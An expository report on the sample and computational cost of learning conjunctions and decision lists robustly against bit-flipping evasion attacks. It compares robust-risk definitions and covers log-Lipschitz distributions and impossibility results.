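# Robustly learning conjunctions and decision lists: how much data and computation it takes

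## What does it mean to learn a Boolean rule robustly?

A Boolean rule takes a string of bits and outputs a single bit. Computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data and computing time learning requires, has identified many Boolean rules that a machine can learn from labelled examples. Conjunctions ("x1 and x4 and x7") and decision lists (chains of if-then-else tests) are among the easiest. In robust learning, the training examples are still clean, but an attacker may flip a few bits of each new input after training, and the learned rule must give the right answer anyway. This report examines how much extra data, and sometimes how much extra computation, robust learning requires.

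### Learning from clean examples

The inputs are the 2^n strings in {0,1}^n, the Boolean hypercube. These strings are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two that differ in one bit. A fixed rule c, called the target, labels each string 0 or 1. The learner knows that c belongs to a concept class C, such as the class of all conjunctions, but not which rule in C it is. Inputs are drawn at random from a probability distribution D on the hypercube.

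*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) set out the framework now called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". The learner receives m labelled examples (x, c(x)), where each x is drawn independently from D, and outputs a rule h, its hypothesis. The standard risk of h is the probability that h(x) ≠ c(x) on a fresh draw x from D. A PAC learner for C must, for every target in C, every distribution D and every choice of ε and δ, output a hypothesis with standard risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The definition allows a failure probability of δ because the sample may be unrepresentative, and a risk of up to ε because a finite sample rarely determines the target exactly. Training and test inputs must come from the same D.

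Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs, and computational complexity is the time it takes to turn them into a rule. Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, calls a learner "economical" if it needs few examples and "efficient" if it needs little computation. A learner can be one without the other. For example, a learner that tries every monotone conjunction on 1,000 variables until one fits the data needs few examples but has 2^1000 candidates to search. Both quantities are usually considered manageable if they grow at most polynomially in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the target, meaning the length of its shortest description.

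A monotone conjunction outputs 1 exactly when every variable in some chosen set equals 1. On six variables, x1 ∧ x4 (∧ means "and") outputs 1 on 110110 and 0 on 011101, because the first bit of 011101 is 0. "Monotone" means the rule contains no negations. A general conjunction may also use literals such as x̄2, which holds when x2 = 0.

The elimination algorithm for monotone conjunctions starts from the strictest hypothesis, the conjunction of all n variables, and throws variables out as positive examples rule them out. If a string has label 1, every variable of the target equals 1 there, so a variable that equals 0 cannot be in the target. Here is a run with target x1 ∧ x4:

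| Example | Label | Deleted | Hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3 ∧ x4 ∧ x5 ∧ x6 |
| 110110 | 1 | x3, x6 | x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x4 ∧ x5 |
| 011101 | 0 | none | x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x4 ∧ x5 |
| 111100 | 1 | x5 | x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x4 |
| 101011 | 0 | none | x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x4 |
| 110101 | 1 | none | x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x4 |

After five examples the hypothesis still includes x2, because no positive example so far has had x2 = 0. The algorithm never deletes a variable that is in the target, so its hypothesis can only err by outputting 0 where the target outputs 1. In this run it errs only on strings with x1 = x4 = 1 and x2 = 0. Under the uniform distribution, which makes all strings equally likely, these strings have total probability 1/8. Drawing any one of them would make the algorithm delete x2, and the hypothesis would then match the target.

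The final hypothesis is consistent, meaning that it agrees with every example in the sample, and the run takes on the order of n × m steps. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) describes a version for general conjunctions that starts from all 2n literals. The hypothesis initially requires both x1 and x̄1, so it outputs 0 on every string until the first positive example arrives.

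### Decision lists

Rivest's paper introduced decision lists. A k-decision list, or k-DL, is an ordered list of pairs, each consisting of a test and an output. A test is a conjunction of at most k literals, an output is 0 or 1, and the last test is always true. To evaluate the list on x, go down it until x satisfies a test, and return the output next to that test. With k = 1, for instance:

(x1, 0), (x2, 1), (x3, 1), (true, 0)

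On 110 this list outputs 0, because x1 = 1 determines the output before x2 is tested. On 010 it outputs 1. The list computes "not x1, and at least one of x2 and x3". Rivest uses it to show that even 1-decision lists can express rules that no single conjunction or disjunction of literals can. Changing the first test to x1 ∧ x̄4 gives a 2-decision list.

Conjunctions are a special case. The rule x1 ∧ x4 ∧ x7 fails as soon as one of its variables equals 0, so a list can simply go through the ways of failing:

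(x̄1, 0), (x̄4, 0), (x̄7, 0), (true, 1)

Because 1-decision lists include all conjunctions, an algorithm that learns 1-decision lists also learns conjunctions, and a proof that no algorithm can learn conjunctions under some condition also applies to decision lists. For larger k, Rivest shows that k-decision lists include all k-CNF formulas (an "and" of clauses, each an "or" of at most k literals), all k-DNF formulas (an "or" of terms, each an "and" of at most k literals), and all decision trees of depth k.

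His learning algorithm builds the list greedily from the top. It looks for a test that at least one example satisfies, where all the examples that satisfy it have the same label v. It appends (test, v) to the list, removes those examples, and repeats until none remain. Suppose the sample is 110 → 0, 010 → 1, 001 → 1, 000 → 0, and the algorithm tries "true" first and then x1, x2 and x3. Every example satisfies "true", but the labels are mixed. Only 110 satisfies x1, so (x1, 0) comes first in the list. Of the remaining three, only 010 satisfies x2, which gives (x2, 1). Then 001 gives (x3, 1), and 000 gives (true, 0). The output is the list above.

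A greedy choice early in the list never leaves the algorithm without a usable test later, because the target is itself a k-decision list that fits the whole sample and therefore fits whatever examples remain. The target's list has a first test that some remaining example satisfies. The target gives the same output to all remaining examples that satisfy this test, so the algorithm can always choose at least this one. A poor early choice can still make the list longer than necessary, and Rivest points out that finding the shortest consistent list is NP-hard.

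The running time depends on the number of possible tests. For n = 1,000 and k = 2, there are 2n², or two million, not counting "true". For any fixed k, the number grows polynomially in n. Treating each test as a new variable turns a k-decision list into a 1-decision list over a longer string, and Gourdeau uses this to reduce learning for general k to the case k = 1.

The cap on test length also prevents a learner from turning each training example into its own item of the list. Such a learner could fit any data quickly, but its rule would be as long as the data, and Rivest warns that such rules may predict poorly.

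### How many examples are enough

Both algorithms output a consistent member of the class, and for a finite class consistency is enough, provided the sample is large enough. Rivest gives the proof, which he takes from Blumer and colleagues. Suppose a rule has standard risk above ε. It gets one random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, so it gets m independent examples right with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The class has |C| members, so the chance that even one such rule fits the whole sample is at most |C| e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives

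m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |C| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every rule with risk above ε has failed on at least one example, so the learner can return any consistent rule.

There are 2^n monotone conjunctions on n variables, one for each set of variables. For n = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/2, the bound is 10 × (693.1 + 0.7), or about 7,000 examples. Raising the probability of success from 1/2 to 0.99 (δ = 0.01) adds only about 40 examples.

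The same formula covers decision lists. Rivest counted on the order of 3^N × N! lists over N tests, since each test can be absent, paired with 0 or paired with 1, and the tests can come in any order. With 1,000 variables there are 2,000 literals to test, so the bound for 1-decision lists is about 154,000 examples. This is much more than 7,000, but the bound still grows only polynomially with the number of variables, because it depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. The same is true of k-decision lists for every fixed k.

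All of this assumes that nobody touches the inputs.

### The attacker

A spam filter might represent each email as 1,000 bits, each recording whether a particular word occurs. If spam is exactly the mail that contains "free", "prize" and "claim", the rule to learn is a monotone conjunction of three variables. Once the filter has learned from labelled mail, a sender can try to get past it by adding or dropping a few words. This is an evasion attack, a change made to an input after training to cause an error. In a poisoning attack, the adversary tampers with the training data instead. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2021), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, point out that work on spam filtering considered evasion attacks as early as 2004, nine years before Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example". The name "robust learning" also covers learning from corrupted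 training data, a different problem for which Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026) report new algorithms in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*.

The attacker has a budget ρ, the largest number of bits it may flip in one input. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ, and the Hamming ball B_ρ(x) contains all strings within distance ρ of x. For example, the ball of radius 1 around 010 is {010, 110, 000, 011}. For n = 1,000 and ρ = 10, a ball contains about 2.7 × 10^23 strings, so checking a rule on each string in turn is infeasible.

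What counts as a successful attack? If the sender deletes "prize" from a spam message, one can judge the filter's answer against the true label of the edited message or against the label of the original. Gourdeau and colleagues define a risk for each reading. For a random x from D, the exact-in-the-ball risk is

R^E_ρ(h, c) = Pr[ there is a z in B_ρ(x) with h(z) ≠ c(z) ],

and the constant-in-the-ball risk is

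R^C_ρ(h, c) = Pr[ there is a z in B_ρ(x) with h(z) ≠ c(x) ].

The formulas differ in a single letter. Both reduce to the standard risk when ρ = 0, but for a positive budget they can give quite different values. An example is n = 3 with the uniform distribution, ρ = 1, the target c = x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3 and the hypothesis h = x1 ∧ x2, which omits x3.

| x | c(x) | h(x) | Exact: attack succeeds? | Constant: attack succeeds? |
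|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | no | yes |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | no | yes |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

The rules disagree only on 110, so the standard risk is 1/8. In the exact sense, the attacker wins on the four strings within one flip of 110, so the risk is 1/2. In the constant sense, the attacker also wins on 011 and 101, because one flip turns either of them into 111, where h outputs 1 although the original label was 0. This counts as an error even though h is correct on 111, and the risk rises to 6/8 = 3/4. The choice between the two measures also matters beyond this example, and the results of Gourdeau and colleagues on decision lists use the exact-in-the-ball risk.

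The error region is the set of strings on which h and c disagree, and the ρ-expansion of a set is the set of all strings within ρ flips of it. The exact-in-the-ball risk is the probability of the ρ-expansion of the error region, which can be large even when the error region is small. Suppose the target on 1,000 variables is the conjunction of x1 to x9, and the elimination algorithm has failed to remove only x10. The two rules disagree only where the first nine bits are 1 and the tenth is 0. Under the uniform distribution this has probability 2^(−10), just under 0.001, which is well below a standard target of ε = 0.1. But an attacker with ten flips can move any input into the error region, so the exact-in-the-ball risk is 1.

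### The robust learner

So the guarantee has to bound the robust risk directly. Gourdeau and colleagues fix a budget ρ(n), which may grow with n, and a class of distributions. Given at least m random labelled examples, a ρ-robust learner for a concept class outputs, with probability greater than 1 − δ, a rule h whose exact-in-the-ball risk at budget ρ(n) is below ε. Here m is a polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the target, and the same polynomial must work for every n, every target in the concept class, every distribution in the fixed class, and all ε and δ.

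This is mostly the PAC definition with a different risk. The learner still trains on clean data, seeing random labelled examples but never an attack. The polynomial limits the number of examples but not the learner's running time, so faster computers would not help with a class that has no robust learner in this sense. The only computational requirement is that evaluating h on a given string takes polynomial time. In ordinary learning, such a condition stops a learner from postponing all the work until somebody asks for a prediction.

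The output also does not have to belong to the concept class. A learner for conjunctions may return a decision list, a large circuit or anything else that is quick to evaluate. This freedom, called improper learning, can make learning much easier even without an attacker. Gourdeau gives the example of rules of the form "T1 or T2 or T3", where each T is a conjunction. Under a standard complexity assumption, no polynomial-time learner can return a good rule of that form. But every such rule is also a 3-CNF formula, and 3-CNF formulas are easy to learn. In the robust setting, the freedom mainly makes negative results stronger, because a proof that no ρ-robust learner exists has to rule out every output the learner could return, not just members of the class.

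The definition also differs from Valiant's by requiring success only on a chosen class of distributions. This makes the guarantee weaker, but the restriction is necessary because, for almost any concept class, no learner succeeds on every distribution once the attacker can flip even a single bit.

### Log-Lipschitz distributions

Most of the positive results assume a distribution in which neighbouring strings have similar probability, rather than holding for every distribution. A distribution D on {0,1}^n is α-log-Lipschitz, for a number α ≥ 1, if |log D(x) − log D(x′)| ≤ log α whenever x and x′ differ in exactly one bit. Equivalently, flipping one bit multiplies or divides the probability of a string by at most α. Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade (2018) call this condition "locally α-smooth" in *Learning using Local Membership Queries*.

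Flipping ρ bits changes the probability by a factor of at most α^ρ. When ρ = log n, this bound is n^(log α), which is polynomial in n if α is constant. With α = 2 and ten flips, the factor is at most 1,024.

Four properties follow from the definition, and the proofs about robust learning use them again and again.

Every bit stays random, since the probability p that x_i = 1 lies between 1/(1+α) and α/(1+α), as does the probability that x_i = 0. To prove these bounds, we can pair each string that has x_i = 1 with the string that differs from it only in bit i. Each member of a pair is at most α times as likely as the other. Summing over all pairs gives p ≤ α(1 − p), so p ≤ α/(1+α). Swapping 0 and 1 gives the lower bound.

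If a distribution is α-log-Lipschitz, then its marginal distribution on any subset of the bits is also α-log-Lipschitz, with the same α. The probability of a partial string is the sum of the probabilities of all its completions, and flipping one bit of the partial string changes each term, and so the sum, by a factor of at most α.

If we condition on any event that depends only on the variables in a set S, the remaining variables also have an α-log-Lipschitz distribution. For example, if x1 to x1000 have such a distribution, then x4 to x1000 still do once we condition on x1 = 1 and x2 = x3.

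For any set S of variables and any choice of values for them, the probability that a random string takes exactly those values lies between (1/(1+α))^|S| and (α/(1+α))^|S|. This follows from fixing the bits one at a time, because the single-bit bound still holds for each bit after conditioning on the earlier ones. For α = 3 and ten bits, the probability lies between about one in a million and 0.056. So a long conjunction is rarely true under such a distribution, but the probability that a short one is true is never very small.

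The uniform distribution satisfies the condition with α = 1 because all strings have the same probability. A product distribution, in which the bits are independent, satisfies it if no bit is too biased. If bit i equals 1 with probability p_i, flipping it multiplies the string's probability by p_i/(1 − p_i) or its inverse, which stays within a factor of α exactly when p_i is between 1/(1+α) and α/(1+α). For example, α = 3 is enough if every bit has a mean between 1/4 and 3/4.

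The bits of a log-Lipschitz distribution can be correlated. In Gourdeau's example, x1 is a fair coin flip, x2 equals x1 with probability η > 1/2, and all other bits are independent fair coin flips. This distribution is log-Lipschitz with α = η/(1 − η). Awasthi and colleagues note that a mixture of α-log-Lipschitz distributions is also α-log-Lipschitz. A mail stream that mixes spam and legitimate mail, each with its own word frequencies, can therefore be log-Lipschitz even though its words are correlated.

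The condition excludes any distribution that gives some string probability zero, so no α is large enough if x2 always equals x1. Rare features are allowed, but they require a large α. By the bound on single bits, a word that appears in one email in a hundred forces α to be at least 99. Even with α = 99, the condition guarantees only that flipping ten bits changes a string's probability by a factor of at most 99^10, or about 9 × 10^19. The theorems treat α as a constant, but that constant would be very large for word-presence bits.

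## Which robust error should be measured?

The exact-in-the-ball risk compares h(z), the learned rule's answer on the altered input, with c(z), and the constant-in-the-ball risk compares it with c(x). A third option is to compare it with h(x), the rule's own answer before the attack. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, compare all three, under the names error-region, corrupted-instance and prediction-change risk. The prediction-change risk is

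R^P_ρ(h) = Pr[ there is a z in B_ρ(x) with h(z) ≠ h(x) ].

This formula doesn't use true labels, so anyone who has the rule and some unlabelled inputs can estimate the prediction-change risk. But this risk is always 0 for a constant rule, however often the rule is wrong.

The three measures agree if the rule is right on every unaltered input and no attack within the budget changes the true label. The second condition can be a fair assumption for photographs, since a change too small to see does not change what the photograph shows. It is much harder to meet on the hypercube, where any rule that is not constant gives different labels to some pair of strings that differ in one bit. Unless the distribution avoids such pairs, the measures differ.

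They can even give opposite results. Suppose n = 3, the attacker can flip one bit, the target is x1, and the inputs 000 and 111 each occur with probability 1/2. The majority rule outputs whichever bit occurs at least twice.

| Rule | Exact-in-the-ball risk | Constant-in-the-ball risk | Prediction-change risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 (the target) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority of the three bits | 1 | 0 | 0 |
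| Always 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The attacker can change 000 to 100, where the target outputs 1 and the majority rule outputs 0. Whether the majority rule is wrong there depends on what the bits represent. If the three bits are copies of one message and the attacker has damaged a copy, the majority rule is right, because it recovers what the sender sent. If x1 records whether an account is overdrawn and the attacker has really withdrawn the money, the majority rule is wrong. We cannot determine mathematically which of these situations a learner faces.

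Diochnos and colleagues compare the definitions on monotone conjunctions under the uniform distribution. They show that a learned conjunction h with |h| variables has a prediction-change risk, at a budget ρ ≥ 1, equal to the sum of the binomial coefficients C(|h|, 0) to C(|h|, ρ), divided by 2^|h|. The attacker needs about |h|/2 flips on average to change the prediction. But the attacker never needs more than one flip beyond the size of the shorter conjunction to reach a point where h and the target c disagree. The gap is wide when h is long and c is short, and Diochnos and colleagues point out that the elimination algorithm (which they call FIND-S) often leads to this case.

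For example, let n = 1,000 and let the target be the conjunction of x1 to x20. A random string has label 1 with probability 2^(−20), about one in a million, so more than 99% of samples of 7,000 examples contain no positive example. The elimination algorithm then deletes nothing and returns the conjunction of all 1,000 variables. With ten flips, the prediction-change risk of this rule is practically zero, because a typical string has about 500 zeros and the attacker would have to flip all of them to change the output. The constant-in-the-ball risk is also about one in a million. But whenever at most ten of the variables x1 to x20 are 0, the attacker can flip them to 1, so that the target outputs 1 while the learned rule still outputs 0. The exact-in-the-ball risk is therefore about 0.59.

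Diochnos and colleagues cite such gaps as a reason to make the exact-in-the-ball risk the default. A defender of the constant-in-the-ball risk could answer that these inputs had label 0 before the attack and the rule still outputs 0, so it has made no error. A stronger objection to the constant-in-the-ball risk concerns how it treats the target.

### A target that fails its own test

The target c has risk 0 under the exact-in-the-ball definition, because c(z) cannot differ from itself. Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, it errs on x whenever some string within the budget has a different true label from x.

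When the target is a monotone conjunction of k variables, the distribution is uniform and the attacker can flip one bit, Gourdeau and colleagues give the target's risk against itself as (k+1)/2^k. The attacker can change the label in two cases. If all k variables equal 1, which has probability 1/2^k, the attacker sets one of them to 0. If exactly one of them equals 0, which has probability k/2^k, the attacker sets that one to 1. With two or more zeros, a single flip is not enough. For the spam rule with three words, the risk is 4/8 = 1/2. With ten flips, the risk is 1 for this rule and for every other conjunction of one to ten variables.

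The rule that always outputs 0 does better than the conjunction that generated the labels. It is wrong only when the true label is 1, which has probability 1/8 for a conjunction of three variables, however many bits the adversary may flip. Gourdeau proves that under the uniform distribution, when the adversary may flip one bit, the constant rule has strictly lower risk than the true rule for every non-constant monotone conjunction.

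The problem is worse for parities, which output 1 when an odd number of the variables in some chosen set equal 1. Flipping any one variable in the set changes the label, so if the set is not empty, the target has constant-in-the-ball risk 1 against itself under every distribution. Under the uniform distribution, either constant rule has a risk of only 1/2. Yet a learner can identify a parity exactly under log-Lipschitz distributions, and so achieve an exact-in-the-ball risk of 0.

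The first two tests of a decision list can be enough to give it risk at least 1/2 against itself under the uniform distribution. Suppose the list begins (x_i, 0), (x_j, 1). On any input with x_j = 1, the output is 0 if x_i = 1 and 1 if x_i = 0, so flipping x_i changes the output. Half of all inputs have x_j = 1.

### Constant rules beat every decision list

A short calculation extends this to all decision lists, all targets and all distributions. Let h be a 1-decision list with first test ℓ and first output v. Whatever x is, the attacker can make ℓ true with at most one flip, and h then outputs v. So the attacker wins on every x whose true label differs from v. The rule that always outputs v loses on exactly those inputs and on no others. Hence, for every budget ρ ≥ 1,

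R^C_ρ(h, c) ≥ Pr[ c(x) ≠ v ] = R^C_ρ(always v, c).

A 1-decision list never has lower constant-in-the-ball risk than the constant rule that always returns the list's first output. This holds for any function c and any tests after the first. For a k-decision list, the attacker may need up to k flips to make the first test true, so the same inequality holds when the flip budget ρ is at least k. This assumes that contradictory tests, which can never be true, have been removed from the list.

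Under some distributions, a rule that is not a decision list can do better than any 1-decision list. In the example with 000 and 111, the majority rule has risk 0 while every 1-decision list has risk at least 1/2. That distribution puts no probability on the strings in between. Under the uniform distribution, if the target is a 1-decision list with first test ℓ and first output v, no rule beats "always v". The proof pairs each string y whose true label differs from v with the string y′ obtained by flipping the variable in ℓ. The test ℓ is false on y and true on y′, so y′ has label v. The attacker can present y′ starting from either string, and whatever a rule outputs on y′, it is wrong for one of the two. No string belongs to two pairs, so every rule errs on at least as many strings as "always v" does. Under an α-log-Lipschitz distribution, the probabilities of the two strings in a pair can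 differ by a factor of α, so another rule could reduce the risk by at most that factor.

Competing with the best decision list is now easy, because the learner only has to count the labels and always predict the more common one. By Hoeffding's inequality, (2/ε²) ln(1/δ) examples are enough to come within ε of the better constant rule with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 that is about 920 examples, whether the inputs have ten bits or a million. But the learner finds out nothing about which bits matter, so if most mail is legitimate, it returns a spam filter that lets everything through.

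This collapse depends on the attacker being able to make the first test true. If the attacker can flip only x101 to x1000, it cannot change the output of the rule x1 ∧ x4 ∧ x7, so the rule has constant-in-the-ball risk 0 against itself. Under the uniform distribution the two constant rules have risks 1/8 and 7/8, so there is something to learn. Restricting the direction of the flips can also help. Suppose the target is a conjunction of 20 variables, and that half of all inputs have all 20 equal to 1 while the other half have at most nine equal to 1. An attacker who can only turn zeros into ones, and can flip at most ten, can raise nine ones to at most 19. The target then has risk 0, and each constant rule has risk 1/2. If the attacker could also turn ones into zeros, a single flip would be enough to change the target's output on any positive input.

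### What the general theory guarantees

The constant-in-the-ball risk has a substantial general theory, which also covers such restricted attackers. The theory replaces the Hamming ball with an arbitrary perturbation map U, where U(x) is the set of inputs the attacker may put in place of x. The data are pairs (x, y), and a rule errs on a pair if it outputs something other than y on at least one input in U(x). When U(x) = B_ρ(x) and y = c(x), the probability of an error is the constant-in-the-ball risk.

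The theory measures the size of a class by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s, some rule in the class produces those labels. The monotone conjunctions on n variables shatter the n strings that have a single 0. A conjunction outputs 0 on the string whose zero is in position i exactly when it contains x_i, so we can produce any labelling by choosing which variables to include. The class cannot shatter n + 1 strings, because that would take 2^(n+1) different rules and there are only 2^n. So d = 1,000 when n = 1,000. In ordinary PAC learning, a class is learnable exactly when d is finite, and returning any rule in the class that fits the training data is enough.

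Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed that robust learning differs on the second point. They built a class of VC dimension at most 1 in which the rules agree on the inputs that a given distribution produces but differ on the points around them. Each rule gives the wrong label at a few points within the attacker's reach, and no two rules share such a point. The learner can use the sample to find which rules are safe around the inputs it has seen, but not around the rest, so any rule it picks from the class is likely to be unsafe around many unseen inputs. No proper learner, which must return a member of the class, can succeed, however large the sample. A constant rule from outside the class would be perfect, because all the labels in this construction are the same.

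If the learner may return something outside the class, finite VC dimension is enough again. For any perturbation map, Montasser and colleagues gave a learner that, when some rule in the class has robust risk 0, needs at most

2^O(d) (1/ε) log(1/ε) + O((1/ε) log(1/δ))

examples. That left an exponential gap between this bound and ordinary learning, where the number of examples grows linearly with d.

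Two papers independently closed the gap in 2026. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, uses bagging, an old technique that trains many rules on random resamples of the data and combines them by a vote. Each rule is trained by robust empirical risk minimization, which returns a rule in the class that errs somewhere in U(x) for as few training examples as possible. When some rule in the class has robust risk 0, the vote has robust risk O((d + log(1/δ))/m) after m examples, with probability at least 1 − δ. Without that assumption, its robust risk exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most O(√((d log² m + log(1/δ))/m)).

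Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, reach the same bound in the first case and remove the extra logarithms in the second. Writing R* for the lowest robust risk in the class, they prove that their learner's risk is at most

R* + C ( √( R* (d + log(1/δ)) / m ) + (d + log(1/δ)) / m ),

where C is a universal constant. In terms of sample size, O((d + log(1/δ))/ε) examples suffice when R* = 0, and O((d + log(1/δ))/ε²) suffice in general. Ordinary PAC learning is the special case U(x) = {x}, and its known lower bounds match both expressions up to constant factors. So for this risk, in the worst case over distributions and perturbation maps, robustness costs no more than a constant factor in data.

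It may still require extra computation. Montasser's learner calls the minimization procedure O(d* + log(1/δ)) times, where d*, the dual VC dimension, is the VC dimension with the roles of rules and inputs exchanged. The value of d* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. For every d, Montasser exhibits a collection of classes that reach this maximum. For any learner that makes fewer than d* calls, there is a class in the collection and a distribution on which its robust risk is above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it uses.

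These theorems tell us very little about decision lists when the attacker can flip any bit. If a 1-decision list has constant-in-the-ball risk 0 at a budget of one or more, then by the calculation above every input has the same label, with probability 1. The first case of the theorem therefore covers only data with a single label. In the general case, R* is never below the risk of the better constant rule, which counting labels already achieves with 920 examples. Montasser and colleagues observe that if the attacker can replace any input with any other, the only rules worth competing with are the two constant ones. For decision lists, one flip is enough to make this true. The theorems are more informative when the attacker can change only some features or can change them in only one direction, and when the data has a wide gap between the two labels and the class contains rules that exploit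 it.

### Why copying labels does not carry over

The 2019 techniques add the points around each training example to the sample and give them that example's label. Gourdeau and colleagues explain that this is why the techniques do not transfer to the exact-in-the-ball risk. The 2026 proofs copy labels in the same way, and Hanneke and Shaeiri's argument is short enough to show exactly where.

Suppose some rule in the class has no robust errors on m training examples. Robust empirical risk minimization returns a rule for each of the 2^m subsets of these examples, and the final classifier is the majority vote of those rules. To estimate its error on new data, we leave out each example i in turn, take the majority vote of the rules from subsets of the remaining examples, and check whether that vote is wrong at some point z_i in U(x_i). Suppose it is wrong for q of the examples. For each of these,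 at least half of the subsets that omit example i produced a rule that is wrong at z_i. Counting over all the subsets, at least one in sixteen produced a rule that is wrong at q/5 or more of the points z_i.

But a rule trained on a subset that includes example i is right at z_i, because it had to output the label y_i everywhere in U(x_i). So a rule that is wrong at r of these points can only come from subsets that omit all r corresponding examples, and there are at most 2^(m−r) of those. Because the class has VC dimension d, it can produce at most about (eq/d)^d different patterns of errors. If q were much larger than d, there would be too few patterns, each coming from too few subsets, to account for a sixteenth of the 2^m subsets. Hanneke and Shaeiri obtain q ≤ 60d. Since the removed example is as random as the others, the expected robust risk is at most about 60d/m.

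The counting argument depends on the claim that including example i forces the rule to give the right answer at z_i. Under the exact-in-the-ball risk, the right answer is c(z_i), which the sample does not contain. Suppose the target is x1 ∧ x4 ∧ x7 and a training example has all three variables equal to 1. Copying its label to the neighbour with x4 = 0 gives that neighbour the label 1, but its true label is 0. Leaving the neighbour unlabelled avoids this mistake, but then the rule may output anything there and the counting argument no longer applies. Gourdeau remarks that enlarging the sample correctly would require knowledge from outside it.

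### The case for the exact-in-the-ball risk

The same missing labels are the main objection to the exact-in-the-ball risk. Evaluating it at a single x requires the true label of every string the attacker can reach, or at least an oracle that reports whether h and c disagree somewhere in the ball. With 1,000 bits and ten flips, no labelled sample contains all those labels. The constant-in-the-ball risk at x depends only on h and the label of x, so finding the worst z requires no further labels, though it may still take a lot of computation. This risk also makes sense when no target function exists, for instance when two people would label the same email differently.

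Gourdeau replies that a learner can have small exact-in-the-ball risk without computing it. The positive results for conjunctions and decision lists use ordinary PAC algorithms, and the proofs use properties of the distribution to show that the robust risk is small when the standard risk is small enough. This is enough for a theorem, but it does not help someone who has trained a filter and wants to test it. That person would have to trust the assumptions about the distribution or get more labels.

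The stronger argument for the exact-in-the-ball risk concerns data near the boundary between the two labels. For a conjunction of k variables, a uniformly random string lies within one flip of a string with the other label with probability (k+1)/2^k. Under the constant-in-the-ball risk, all of this probability counts as error even for the target itself, so the risk is useful only when the distribution leaves a margin around the boundary. Gourdeau illustrates the difference with two standard image collections. In CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of objects, a small change does not turn a boat into a dog. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a few strokes can turn a 3 into an 8, and a classifier that then outputs "8" is correct. Log-Lipschitz distributions on the hypercube resemble MNIST in this respect, since they leave no gap between the two labels. The two risks also differ when the attacker's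 budget is large enough to reach every string. A constant rule then minimizes the constant-in-the-ball risk, while a low exact-in-the-ball risk requires h to equal c everywhere.

A compromise, which Diochnos and colleagues attribute to Suggala and colleagues, counts an attack only if h(z) differs from both c(z) and c(x). With two labels, the attacker must therefore make the rule err without changing the true label. The target then has risk 0 against itself, and so does the majority rule in the example with 000 and 111. Computing this risk still requires the true label of the altered input, so the compromise does not answer the main objection to the exact-in-the-ball risk.

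Gourdeau does not claim that one definition is right for every problem. Gourdeau chose the exact-in-the-ball risk because most earlier work had used the other definition, and the exact-in-the-ball risk was much less well understood.

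## Can anything be learned robustly under every distribution?

Rivest's algorithm learns decision lists under every distribution without knowing which one produced the data. Almost no concept class has such a learner under the exact-in-the-ball risk. Gourdeau and colleagues published this impossibility theorem in 2019, with a journal version in 2021. The theorem holds even when the attacker can flip only one bit, so it also holds for attackers who can flip more bits.

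According to the theorem, a concept class is efficiently robustly learnable under all distributions if and only if it is what Gourdeau and colleagues call trivial. This means that, for every n, the class contains at most two rules on {0,1}^n and, if there are two, they differ on every string. The two constant rules form a trivial class, and so do x1 and its negation x̄1. One labelled example is enough to identify the target in such a class. Even the class containing only x1 and x2 is not trivial, because these two rules agree whenever the two bits are equal.

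### Two rules that no sample can tell apart

Suppose a single fair coin flip sets both x1 and x2, so they are always equal, and the other bits are independent fair coin flips. The target is either the rule x1 or the rule x2. The two rules agree on every example, so a learner cannot tell from a sample which one is the target. This does no harm in ordinary learning, because the wrong rule still has standard risk 0.

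But from any input, the attacker can flip x1 and reach a string where the two rules disagree. Their exact-in-the-ball risk against each other is therefore 1. Here is how four possible outputs of a learner do when the attacker has one flip:

| Learned rule | Standard risk | Robust risk if the target is x1 | Robust risk if the target is x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 ∧ x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
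| x1 ∨ x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Hedging between the two targets with the rule x1 ∧ x2 makes things worse. This rule outputs 0 when exactly one of the two bits is 1. Whichever target is true, that output is wrong on one of the two mixed patterns, and the attacker can reach either pattern with one flip. The elimination algorithm returns this rule once it has seen enough examples to delete the other variables, because x1 and x2 equal 1 in every positive example.

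A learner that tosses a coin to choose between x1 and x2 has an expected robust risk of 1/2 for either target. No rule can beat 1/2 for both targets, even if it also uses the remaining bits. The reason is an inequality that holds for any rules c1, c2 and h, any distribution and any budget:

R^E_ρ(c1, c2) ≤ R^E_ρ(h, c1) + R^E_ρ(h, c2).

Gourdeau calls this the triangle inequality for robust risk. It holds because there are only two labels. If the attacker can reach a string z with c1(z) ≠ c2(z) from an input x, then h(z) differs from c1(z) or from c2(z), so x counts towards at least one of the two risks on the right.

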